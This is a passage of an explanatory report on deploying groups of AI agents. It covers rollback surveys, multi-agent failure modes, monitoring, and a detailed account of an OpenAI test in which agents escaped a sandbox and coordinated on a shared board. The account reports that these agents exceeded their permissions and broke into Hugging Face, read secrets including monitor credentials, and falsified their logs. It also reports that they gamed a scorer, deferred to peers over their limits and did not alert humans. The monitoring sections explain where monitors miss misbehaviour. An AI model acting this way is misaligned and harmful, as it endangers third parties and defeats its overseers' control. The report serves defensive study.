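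This growth doesn't refute Gartner's forecast, which has until the end of 2027 to come true. A company can cancel some agent projects, expand others and still tell McKinsey that it is scaling agents. About 20% of respondents also said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, which offers some support for cost as a reason to stop.

Adoption figures can be a badly misleading measure of withdrawals. In a survey by KPMG, another consultancy, the share of companies that reported deploying agents fell from 42% to 26% in one quarter. That drop would mean that more than a third of the companies using agents gave them up within three months, but KPMG said it did not reflect what it saw at leading companies. A change in who answered the survey, or in what they counted as deployment, seems more likely than a mass withdrawal that went unnoticed elsewhere.

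### What companies say about rollbacks

Sinch's survey is more useful here than the forecasts because it covers past events. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". If respondents read the question carefully, their answers exclude projects that companies dropped because of cost or weak results.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, due to a leak of personal or other data | 30.7% |
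| Yes, due to hallucination (false statements by the agent) or risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, due to lack of auditability | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3% |

The four "yes" answers add up to the 74% in the headline, but they do not all describe misbehaviour. A company might withdraw an agent for lack of auditability, meaning it cannot reconstruct what the agent did, even if the agent did nothing wrong. The answers about data leaks and false statements total 51.5%, which is a better rough estimate of the share of companies that had stopped an agent over something it did. Even this may be too high, since a leak can result from a badly configured database rather than the agent's choices.

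Because the survey question uses the word "ever", it doesn't measure how many times a company stopped or withdrew agents. A company that shut down the same agent six times would give the same answer as one that rolled back a single agent for an afternoon. The survey also doesn't cover how long the agents stayed off or whether companies redeployed them.

Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An outside panel company recruited them, and Sinch paid for the research. The 74% applies only to organisations that had already deployed an agent, and Sinch does not say how many had. The survey covers agents that communicate with customers by message, voice or email, not programming agents like the ones in the migration. It also does not show whether the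 agents worked in groups.

Companies that described their guardrails as fully mature had a higher rollback rate, at 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets a company see failures that others miss. That's plausible, but these companies may also have run more agents for longer, giving them more chances to have rolled one back. This fits Sinch's finding that financial services companies were twice as likely to be at the most advanced stage of deployment with each step up in guardrail maturity. Neither explanation suggests that guardrails cause failures.

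Another vendor, Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of the organisations it surveyed reported project failure or a negative return on investment. This result and Sinch's could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. A company might withdraw a customer service agent after a data leak, repair it, put it back and later call the project a success. It would answer "yes" to Sinch and report no failure to Jitterbit.

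Each result also suits the company that published it. Sinch's gives businesses a reason to worry about what they build their agents on, and Jitterbit's gives them a reason to automate more. That is a good reason not to treat 74% or 2.5% as settled, though it doesn't make either survey false. I would put more weight on Sinch's figure for the narrow question of whether large companies ever withdraw agents, because Sinch asked about that directly.

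### Agents that pause by design

Companies that get agents into regular use tend to give them little freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of those 86 reported how many steps their agent takes before a person has to intervene. The number was no more than about ten for 68% of them and fewer than five for 47%.

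These pauses are routine and are not a sign of misbehaviour, but they mean that many business agents regularly stop to wait for a person. This would be hard to keep up with a large group of agents. If each of the ten workers in the migration needed 200 steps to translate its module and paused after every ten steps, people would have to review the work 200 times.

The teams also restricted what their agents could do between pauses. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task, but the order and the goal are fixed. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely,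 inside a sandbox with strict automated checks.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to gain control and reliability. This probably prevents some emergency halts, since an agent that can only read a database cannot delete it. But the study did not compare how often restricted and unrestricted agents had to stop, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

It also found a reason for rollbacks unrelated to agents breaking rules. Instructions and tests that work with one model can fail with its successor, so some teams keep an older model running alongside the new one. A company that returns to the old model after a bad upgrade has rolled back its agent, even if the agent never exceeded its permissions.

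The study is weak evidence about failure rates because Pan and colleagues looked for systems that had reached users, so projects that companies had already cancelled are mostly missing. They also found many respondents through their own professional networks and events, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The results also don't show how many companies run groups of agents. Of the 22 systems with data on this point, 59% used more than one model, but a single agent can use several models. A voice agent, for example, may use one model to decide what to say and another to turn that text into speech.

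The data date from April to November 2025, and companies have probably loosened their controls since. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 75% were piloting, deploying or had deployed some form of agent, while only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. Sumner's 2026 rewrite of Bun, for example, involved much longer-running work. If more companies work this way, they will plan fewer pauses, and operators will depend more on noticing trouble as it happens.

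### Repeated halts in groups of agents

No published source appears to measure how often companies have to stop the same multi-agent system more than once. The closest figure is another forecast, from Gartner (2026), which predicted in April that by 2028, 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. But a minor incident does not necessarily force a company to stop a system, and the forecast covers chatbots and other applications as well as agents.

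Sinch's 74% is the share of companies with at least one rollback, so it can't be used as the rate per agent, which could be much lower. Jitterbit's average respondent had 28 agents. If every company in Sinch's survey also had 28, and each agent had the same independent chance of a rollback, a chance of slightly under 5% per agent would be enough to produce the 74%. With five agents per company, the chance would have to be about 24%. Neither 5% nor 24% is an estimate of the true rate, because the real numbers of agents are unknown and failures are rarely independent when agents share a model or an access key.

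IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that in a recent project for a professional services firm, testers at Scale AI got agents to break their rules 68% of the time. Test results like this also can't substitute for data on how often companies stop or withdraw agents, because the testers were trying to make the agents fail and most employees giving an agent a task are not.

Small stops may be the most common kind, but they are the least likely to appear in surveys or newspapers, because an engineer who restarts an agent stuck in a loop would probably not report it as a governance failure. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security told IT Brew that a rogue agent is usually stuck in a loop that wastes tokens. He compared shutting down a whole system over one agent to closing an assembly plant because one machine had a problem. JetStream sells a product that isolates and restarts single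 agents, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits the early malfunctions in Anthropic's research system.

The company in the migration therefore has no published rate of stops to plan with. It could run a few smaller jobs first and count its own stops, recording the cause, scope and length of each. It would need to count stops for a worker stuck in a loop separately from stops for a worker that opened the customer database, because the two problems need very different repairs.

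## Why do groups of agents go off-script in ways that single agents do not?

Even if the company in the migration tests each of its ten workers alone and finds that they all behave well, the group can still go wrong. The basic reason, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is that each agent sees only part of the situation, and what worked for one agent alone may not work when several interact. Upgrading the model can also change how the whole group behaves, so the company would have to test again afterward.

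Some of the added risk comes from doing more work. If ten agents each translate one module, and each has a 2% chance of misreading something important, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. But a single agent translating all ten modules would run much the same risk. The failures specific to groups begin when one agent uses another's output as its input.

### Four ways a group goes wrong

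In a group, one agent's guess can reach the others as fact. Worker 3 translates the module that handles prices, finds no documentation, and guesses that the old code stores prices in whole cents, when it actually stores them in tenths of a cent. Worker 3 doesn't say in its report that this was a guess, and the orchestrator copies "prices are in cents" into everyone's instructions. The other nine workers write code and tests on that basis, and the tests pass. A single agent could make the same guess, but it would usually still have the reasoning behind it and might go back to check. The other workers have only the conclusion, and it seems confirmed because all ten modules agree.

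Agents can also get stuck waiting for one another. Worker 4 pauses until it learns what format worker 7's module will produce, while worker 7 waits to learn what format worker 4 expects. Both report that they are in progress, so the orchestrator leaves them alone. Agents can also get stuck in a loop of revisions, which uses more compute. Worker 5 reviews worker 4's code and returns it for being slow. Worker 4 makes it faster but harder to read, and worker 5 returns it for being hard to read. Each reply is a sensible response to the last message, and nobody has told either agent when to stop. Each worker's log looks like progress, so the loop is harder to spot than a single agent running the same command two hundred times.

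Conflicting changes are the most familiar problem, since human programmers have it too. Workers 2 and 9 each copy a shared settings file, edit and test the copy, then save it back. Worker 9 saves last, from a copy that predates worker 2's edit, so worker 2's edit is lost. Sumner's agents undid one another's work for a similar reason. Other shared resources can cause conflicts too. If all ten workers run their tests at once and overload the test server, some may mistake the resulting failures for bugs and start changing code that was correct.

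Finally, one agent can adopt another's goal. In the shared package folder, worker 8 finds a note from worker 2 telling everyone to get the tests passing by midnight, whatever it takes. Nobody at the company set that deadline. A model receives both its operator's instructions and another agent's note as text. The harness can label messages that pass through it, as Claude Code's does, but it may not label a note in a folder. If worker 8 follows the note, it uses its own permissions to pursue worker 2's goal.

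Many of the group failures that *Risk Analysis Techniques* covers involve agents "failing incompetently", meaning that they are unreliable. It also describes agents that "fail competently" by skilfully pursuing their own goals in ways that cause trouble for the group. Worker 8 fits neither description well, because it may be skilful and cooperative and still do something the company forbade.

### What controlled studies have found

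Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they studied seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents, on more than 200 tasks. Human annotators labelled what had gone wrong in records of the agents' work, and their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The study found 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

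| Category | Examples | Approximate share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Ambiguous roles, no rule for when to stop | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | Lost information, conflicting assumptions | 37% |
| Checking and finishing | Wrong acceptance criteria, the wrong agent ending the job early | 21% |

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a group fails. The largest category is mostly due to the system's design, which operators can change. The study also found that groups often did barely better than single agents.

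Three of the problems in the migration fit this catalogue. The review loop had no rule for stopping, and the pricing error combined a hidden assumption with tests that could not expose it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which draws on the same study and its more than 1,600 annotated records, lists the third problem, competition for resources, among the design faults. Worker 8's adoption of an unauthorised goal does not clearly fit any of the categories. The best evidence on that kind of failure comes from the Hugging Face incident.

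*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed attempts in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. The tasks included medical questions, coding, finance and ethics. The failures came more often from agents not correcting an error or settling on a bad joint decision than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared just after agents first saw one another's answers. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the majority suppressed it.

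This supports the pricing example, where the damage came from agreement more than from the original guess. But because the sample contains only failures, it can't show whether discussion does more harm than good. There may be many other cases in which an agent rightly changed its mind after seeing a better answer.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of group: agents working independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents dealing directly with one another, and a hybrid. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The experiment standardised the tools, prompts and computing resources, because otherwise a group might do better just by using more computing resources.

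The results depended on whether the form of coordination suited the task, and a poor match made performance worse. Stronger models did better on average under all five designs, so some of the failures in older studies have probably become less common. But the Hugging Face agents, which ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models in July 2026, still overwrote one another's work and acted on unchecked claims.

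*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents used while building applications. Tokens per agent fell as the group grew to around eight agents, then rose, while the total kept rising. The company's eleven agents are a little past that point, but I wouldn't cut three of them on this evidence, because the study didn't measure errors and the best size for another job could be quite different. Sumner's rewrite of Bun, for example, used far more agents at once.

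### How far orchestration and checking help

These are arguably management problems with known solutions. The company can give each shared file one owner, set time limits on waiting, and require workers to label their guesses. It can also compare the new code's output with the old program's, which would expose the pricing error immediately.

An orchestrator reduces the number of channels to keep track of. If all eleven agents could message one another, there would be 55 pairs. The company's rule that workers may message only the orchestrator cuts this to ten. But a mistake by the orchestrator reaches every agent, as the claim about cents did.

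*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same small step and accepting the answer they agree on. If three agents each have an independent 5% chance of making an error, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is about 0.7%. But if all three use the same model and misread the same ambiguous instruction, the chance stays at 5%. Pitre and colleagues' findings suggest that agents can also lose this independence by seeing one another's answers too soon, so a company using this method should probably collect the answers before the agents confer.

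Better instructions solve only some of these problems. Clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough on their own, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes what seems to be an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study. Sumner did get his agents working again by banning a few commands, but a ban like this can fix a conflict that somebody has already seen and is much less likely to prevent the next one.

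Groups make most sense when a job divides into parts that agents can do separately and somebody can check afterwards, as in web research and much of the work of translating a large program. They make less sense when each step depends heavily on the one before, because the agents then spend their time waiting or passing on context. The Hugging Face agents also benefited from working as a group, although OpenAI had not meant them to be one. According to Wijk and colleagues, they reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

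### The warnings before the attack

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, in an environment with no internet access. While looking for a way round the restriction, it wrote a file to Artifactory, the service from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages. Four days later another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a missing protein database file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says they could do this without breaking into anything because they all had the same credentials for the service.

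| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Started leaving notes for one another | No response on record |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
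| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

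Before OpenAI restarted the tests, some of its staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board. One team had seen the board in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had traced the activity to a test whose agents were using it. But the leaders responsible for the July incident did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

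Staff dealt with the July outage largely as a security problem. They blocked the route by which agents had become administrators, removed the shared credentials from new jobs and told the maker of Artifactory about the flaw. These steps were useful, but they did not address the agents' tendency to look for one another. The main model involved had been in training while the old board existed. Erasing the messages did not change what the model had learned, and agents were communicating through the rebuilt service by 8 July.

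OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on how serious the missed signals were. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's blog post says "should have". The blog post seems more accurate, because staff could have noticed that agents meant to work alone were talking to one another, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

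The delay also gave the agents time inside OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets (items such as passwords and access keys), including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Twelve hundred agents on one board

In the July test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on a board that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

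The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent, which arrived roughly ten hours after the first message with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent began assigning work, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents then delegated parts of those assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

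The board acquired something like an orchestrator, although no operator had appointed one. Some agents looked for software flaws, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated. Long-running agents recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and asked them to take part in experiments that could wreck the recruits' own tasks. One recruit hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective," and eventually agreed.

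On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. The next morning it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another agent confirmed it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. In total, about 700 agents joined the attack, and they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers.

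Much of this effort was based on an error that had spread as fact. Many agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this. The original agent passed the claim to its successor as established, and agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer, and OpenAI says the whole effort didn't improve their scores.

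Agents did correct some other errors on the board. When they noticed that their computing environments sometimes restarted, one suggested that a lack of memory was causing it. Others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the idea lost support. They may have been able to correct this error because they could observe the restarts, whereas the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down. This is a reason for the company in the migration to give its workers a way to check important claims against the old program.

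### "Hold", "veto" and "stop"

Conflicts were common because so many agents used the same services, so the agents developed their own conventions for dealing with them. One agent might be the "owner" of a piece of work, and others could post "hold", "veto" or "stop".

Sometimes this worked fairly well. In one team, a single agent was responsible for a shared file. The file disappeared and the agent stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It announced that it would restore the file after a countdown unless someone vetoed it, and it did so when no one objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The teammate avoided waiting indefinitely, as workers 4 and 7 had, because it set a deadline and told the others about it.

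In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Some agents ignored holds. One agent asked everyone to wait, then found that another had changed its code, so its next job would have run the wrong code.

Agents also could not be sure who was giving the orders, since any of them could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and 429 messages carried valid signatures. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

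These conventions mostly kept agents out of one another's way so that the work could continue, so they aren't evidence that the agents were easy to stop. During the attack, one agent asked the rest to wait while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and they did.

In one exception, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person. The email was never sent, but the agents that respected this limit were still taking part in a break-in.

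### Why so many agents joined

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended route, which would be more than the 198 unsolved tasks. Perhaps models earned credit for some of these by another route, since OpenAI's scorer did not check which route they used. Either way, the agents had no acceptable way to say that a task could not be done. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

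Most agents also had a reason of their own to join. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the collective. An agent could have several motives, and they did not have time to check the classifications closely. Still, the results suggest that the agents were not simply obeying one another. The agents were stuck on similar problems and found what looked like a shared solution on the board.

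Other agents' messages mattered most when an agent had doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to approve the action. This is the same problem as worker 8's, but in a real system.

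Another agent noted that the attack was outside its task's scope, but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But nobody who could end the attack learned of the refusals. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that alerting a human wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it.

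OpenAI attributes agents' habit of seeking each other out to its own training, in which models learn to share work through its official collaboration tool. It believes some models generalised from this and learned to collaborate even without the tool. Typically, an agent left itself a note in a shared service, another agent found it, and the two started to exchange information. When this helped them earn a reward, training reinforced it.

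OpenAI's review of one training run offers some support for its explanation but doesn't prove it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Training also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting faults in their environment when the proper tools didn't work. A better test would be to train the same model without the collaboration tool and see whether the habit still appeared, but OpenAI has not reported doing that.

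The similarity between the agents probably also mattered. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood messages so terse that an outsider would struggle to follow them, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Most companies that run a group of agents will create the same conditions, since they will usually rent one or two models and run many copies.

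### What the outside investigators could establish

Much of this account depends on Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They are from METR and Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of its computing credits. OpenAI first gave them a small set of transcripts it had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, it provided a much fuller set, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

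The investigators' evidence about what happened on the board is fairly strong. To check how complete it was, they took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. The transcripts are a little less reliable because about 7% contain entries that agents falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

They had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that the model made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

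The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigators also did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

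So on the conduct of the agents, there is good independent evidence. On the cause, there is mainly OpenAI's word.

### What carries over to agents that customers use

The incident is weak evidence about how often customers' agents will behave like this, because the test ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, including filters that would probably have blocked the ExploitGym tasks from the start. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. Based on preliminary tests, OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

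These are OpenAI's own tests, and they measure how the safeguards affect individual agents' behaviour. A group with a shared channel may not become safer in the same proportion. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that safeguards cut the share of agents that would find and post a way round some barrier to one in a hundred. A group of ten would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such agent. A group of 1,200 would probably still include about twelve, and the rest could use what they posted, so a low rate for each agent can still be a problem for a large group.

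GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement also suggests that this behavior isn't limited to exotic prototypes. Agents running that model, which OpenAI sells, used the board, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data into a public dataset. However, the model played a much smaller part than the prototype, and the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

The conditions that brought the agents together are fairly ordinary. The agents could all write to one service, they used the same credentials, some of them had tasks they could not finish, and they had plenty of time. The migration also has a shared repository and one access key. If one of the old tests checks for a behaviour that the new system can't reproduce, the migration will also include an impossible task.

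The company can easily remove some of these conditions by giving each worker its own key and letting a worker finish a task by explaining why a test cannot pass. OpenAI is now training its models in a similar way. It rewards them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It has not yet published results showing how well this works in a large group.

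## How do operators watch agents that work together?

Even if the company in the migration gives each worker its own key and a proper way to report an impossible test, it will still have eleven agents working faster than anyone can read. To supervise them, it needs a record of what each agent did and at whose request, and a monitor that reviews the record while they work.

### One record for eleven agents

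An operator reading eleven separate logs could see what each agent did, but not who had asked for it. A trace links the log entries by labeling each one with identifiers for the whole job, the entry itself, and its parent, which is the entry that led to it. An operator can follow the parents from any tool call back to the orchestrator's assignment and then to the company's original request.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software teams also use to trace ordinary programs, calls each entry in a trace a span. Its conventions for generative AI give common steps standard names, so tools from different suppliers can read the same trace. Starting an agent is `invoke_agent`, a request to the model is `chat`, and a tool call is `execute_tool`. In 2025 OpenTelemetry still classed these conventions as in development, so the names may change between versions.

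Suppose worker 6 lacks realistic data for its tests. A shortened trace might look like this:

| Time | Span | Parent | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | 1 | None | `invoke_agent`, orchestrator | Move the code to the new system |
| 10:02:10 | 2 | 1 | `invoke_agent`, worker 6 | Translate the invoice module |
| 10:31:04 | 3 | 2 | `execute_tool`, run tests | Three tests fail for lack of data |
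| 10:31:20 | 4 | 2 | `chat` | The model asks to read a settings file |
| 10:31:26 | 5 | 2 | `execute_tool`, read file | The file contains the address of the customer database |
| 10:32:02 | 6 | 2 | `execute_tool`, edit file | The test settings now contain that address |
| 10:32:15 | 7 | 2 | `execute_tool`, run tests | All tests pass |

The last column is the useful one, but the company may not have it. The conventions leave out prompts, tool inputs and results by default because these can contain private data, so somebody has to turn on recording for them. Without them, the trace shows only that worker 6 read a file, edited a file and ran its tests twice, which is normal for a programming agent.

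Even the full trace doesn't prove that worker 6 read customer records. The database's log might show that somebody used the migration's access key to read 2,000 of them at 10:32:16. If all eleven agents share the key, the company has to match the times in the log and the trace to work out which agent used it. With a separate key for each worker, the log would identify worker 6 directly.

A trace also misses communication that the harness didn't carry. When worker 2 leaves a note in the package folder and worker 8 reads it, the trace shows a write in one branch and a read in another but doesn't link them. The company has to search for files that one worker wrote and others opened.

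None of this monitoring works if agents can change the record. An agent can also disable monitoring through an apparent misunderstanding. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications.

Other agents have altered records more deliberately. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own activity records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The figures may differ because the first counts attempts and the second counts false entries that remained. Even 7% is too high for a company to let agents keep the only copy of their activity records.

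The harness or a separate service should write the log where agents don't have permission to edit or delete it. Agents also should not be able to read the monitor's passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The company should keep copies of what agents store in shared services. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' first message board when they rebuilt the package service.

### The action, the trajectory and the group

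The simplest monitor checks one action at a time. According to The Indian Express, METR has described a basic version in which an AI system reviews each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the work and sends the action to a person. METR also noted that this can fail if a harmful action falls outside what the monitor checks for or never reaches the monitor, if the monitor misses it, or if the person approves it by mistake.

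Worker 6 would probably get past such a monitor. It is allowed to read settings files, edit its own tests and run them, but together these actions break the rule about the live customer database.

A trajectory monitor reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and assesses where it is leading, so it has a better chance of catching misbehavior spread across steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI added one after its long-running model evaded a scanner in this way. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

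Slow changes are harder to catch this way. Chetan Arora, the Monash University specialist, told The Indian Express that an agent may gradually gain access to more tools and systems without anyone reassessing whether it still needs them. He also said current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and agents that use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended.

A group of agents can break a rule even when each agent's actions are acceptable on their own. Suppose the company has a test copy of its customer data and lets each worker read only 100 records, so that no agent holds a large part of the list. Each worker saves its 100 records in the shared repository as test data for its module. All ten have stayed within their limits, but the repository now holds up to 1,000 customers' records, and any worker can read them all. A monitor that follows one worker at a time would find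 nothing wrong, so the company would need to add up the records across all ten.

Other group patterns need the same kind of comparison:

| What to check | Possible problem in the migration | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | Workers 2 and 8 pass notes through a folder | Both need the same package |
| Shared files | Several workers change one settings file | The orchestrator gave them turns |
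| Repeated work | Three workers translate one module | Someone wanted to compare the results |
| Many agents, one target | Most workers contact the same server within an hour | The server runs their tests |

Simple counts can help with the last of these. If each of the ten workers has a 5% chance of opening a certain folder in any hour, and they act independently, three or more will open it in the same hour only about 1% of the time. When that happens, their actions probably have a common cause.

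It could be a note from worker 2 or the orchestrator's instructions. An operator could usually tell which from the trace, because an assignment from the orchestrator appears as the parent of each worker's actions and a note in a folder does not.

Monitoring a group of agents gets much harder when they belong to different companies. Arora points out that if the agents exchange data or negotiate, neither company can see the whole interaction, and he says there aren't yet good tools for this. The migration avoids the problem because one company runs all eleven agents.

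### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI runs too many agents for people to read their transcripts, and having a capable model read everything would be expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitor with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early layers review a lot of activity using little computing power, while the later ones use more on fewer cases.

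Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns associated with unwanted behaviour. They work on the numbers a model produces internally as it processes text. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI set them to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms. A random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag still goes on to the next layer.

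If the probes flagged a hypothetical 2% of activity, the next layer would receive about 7% once the random sample was added. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI includes the sample because it is still testing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample is better at catching repeated behaviour than single events. Something the probes miss once has a 5% chance of reaching the next layer. If they miss the same thing 45 times, and OpenAI samples each occasion separately, the chance that at least one reaches that layer is about 90%.

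Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Internal Codex traffic and training runs for the most capable models skip the probes and start at this layer.

For those two kinds of work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn (when the agent hands back control) and whenever the agent condenses its history. Since a turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. Even that would be too slow to prevent what worker 6 did in 71 seconds. A monitor like this can find the breach and limit what follows, but the company would have to block the first query at the database or in the harness to prevent it.

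Layer 2 is an investigating agent, which takes over when the reviewer flags something. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, including parts that no longer fit in that agent's context, and can run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. It also checks what an evaluation was for, because a security test may require the agent to attack a program. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator for security incidents that may need intervention and another for behaviour worth studying.

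Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with other evidence, such as network logs and earlier incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. In the migration, Layer 3 would catch worker 6 through the database log even if its transcript looked harmless.

High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running paging everywhere around the clock. Alerts about training of the most capable models can wake staff at any hour, while most other alerts wait until working hours. Paging for internal Codex traffic was off altogether.

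Going by these accounts, the system mostly monitors individual agents. Layer 3 could detect several agents contacting one server, and OpenAI's alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns. But no layer seems to be dedicated to tracking which agents communicate with one another. This is surprising after an incident that depended on a message board, though OpenAI may track this without having described it.

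### When models stop showing their reasoning

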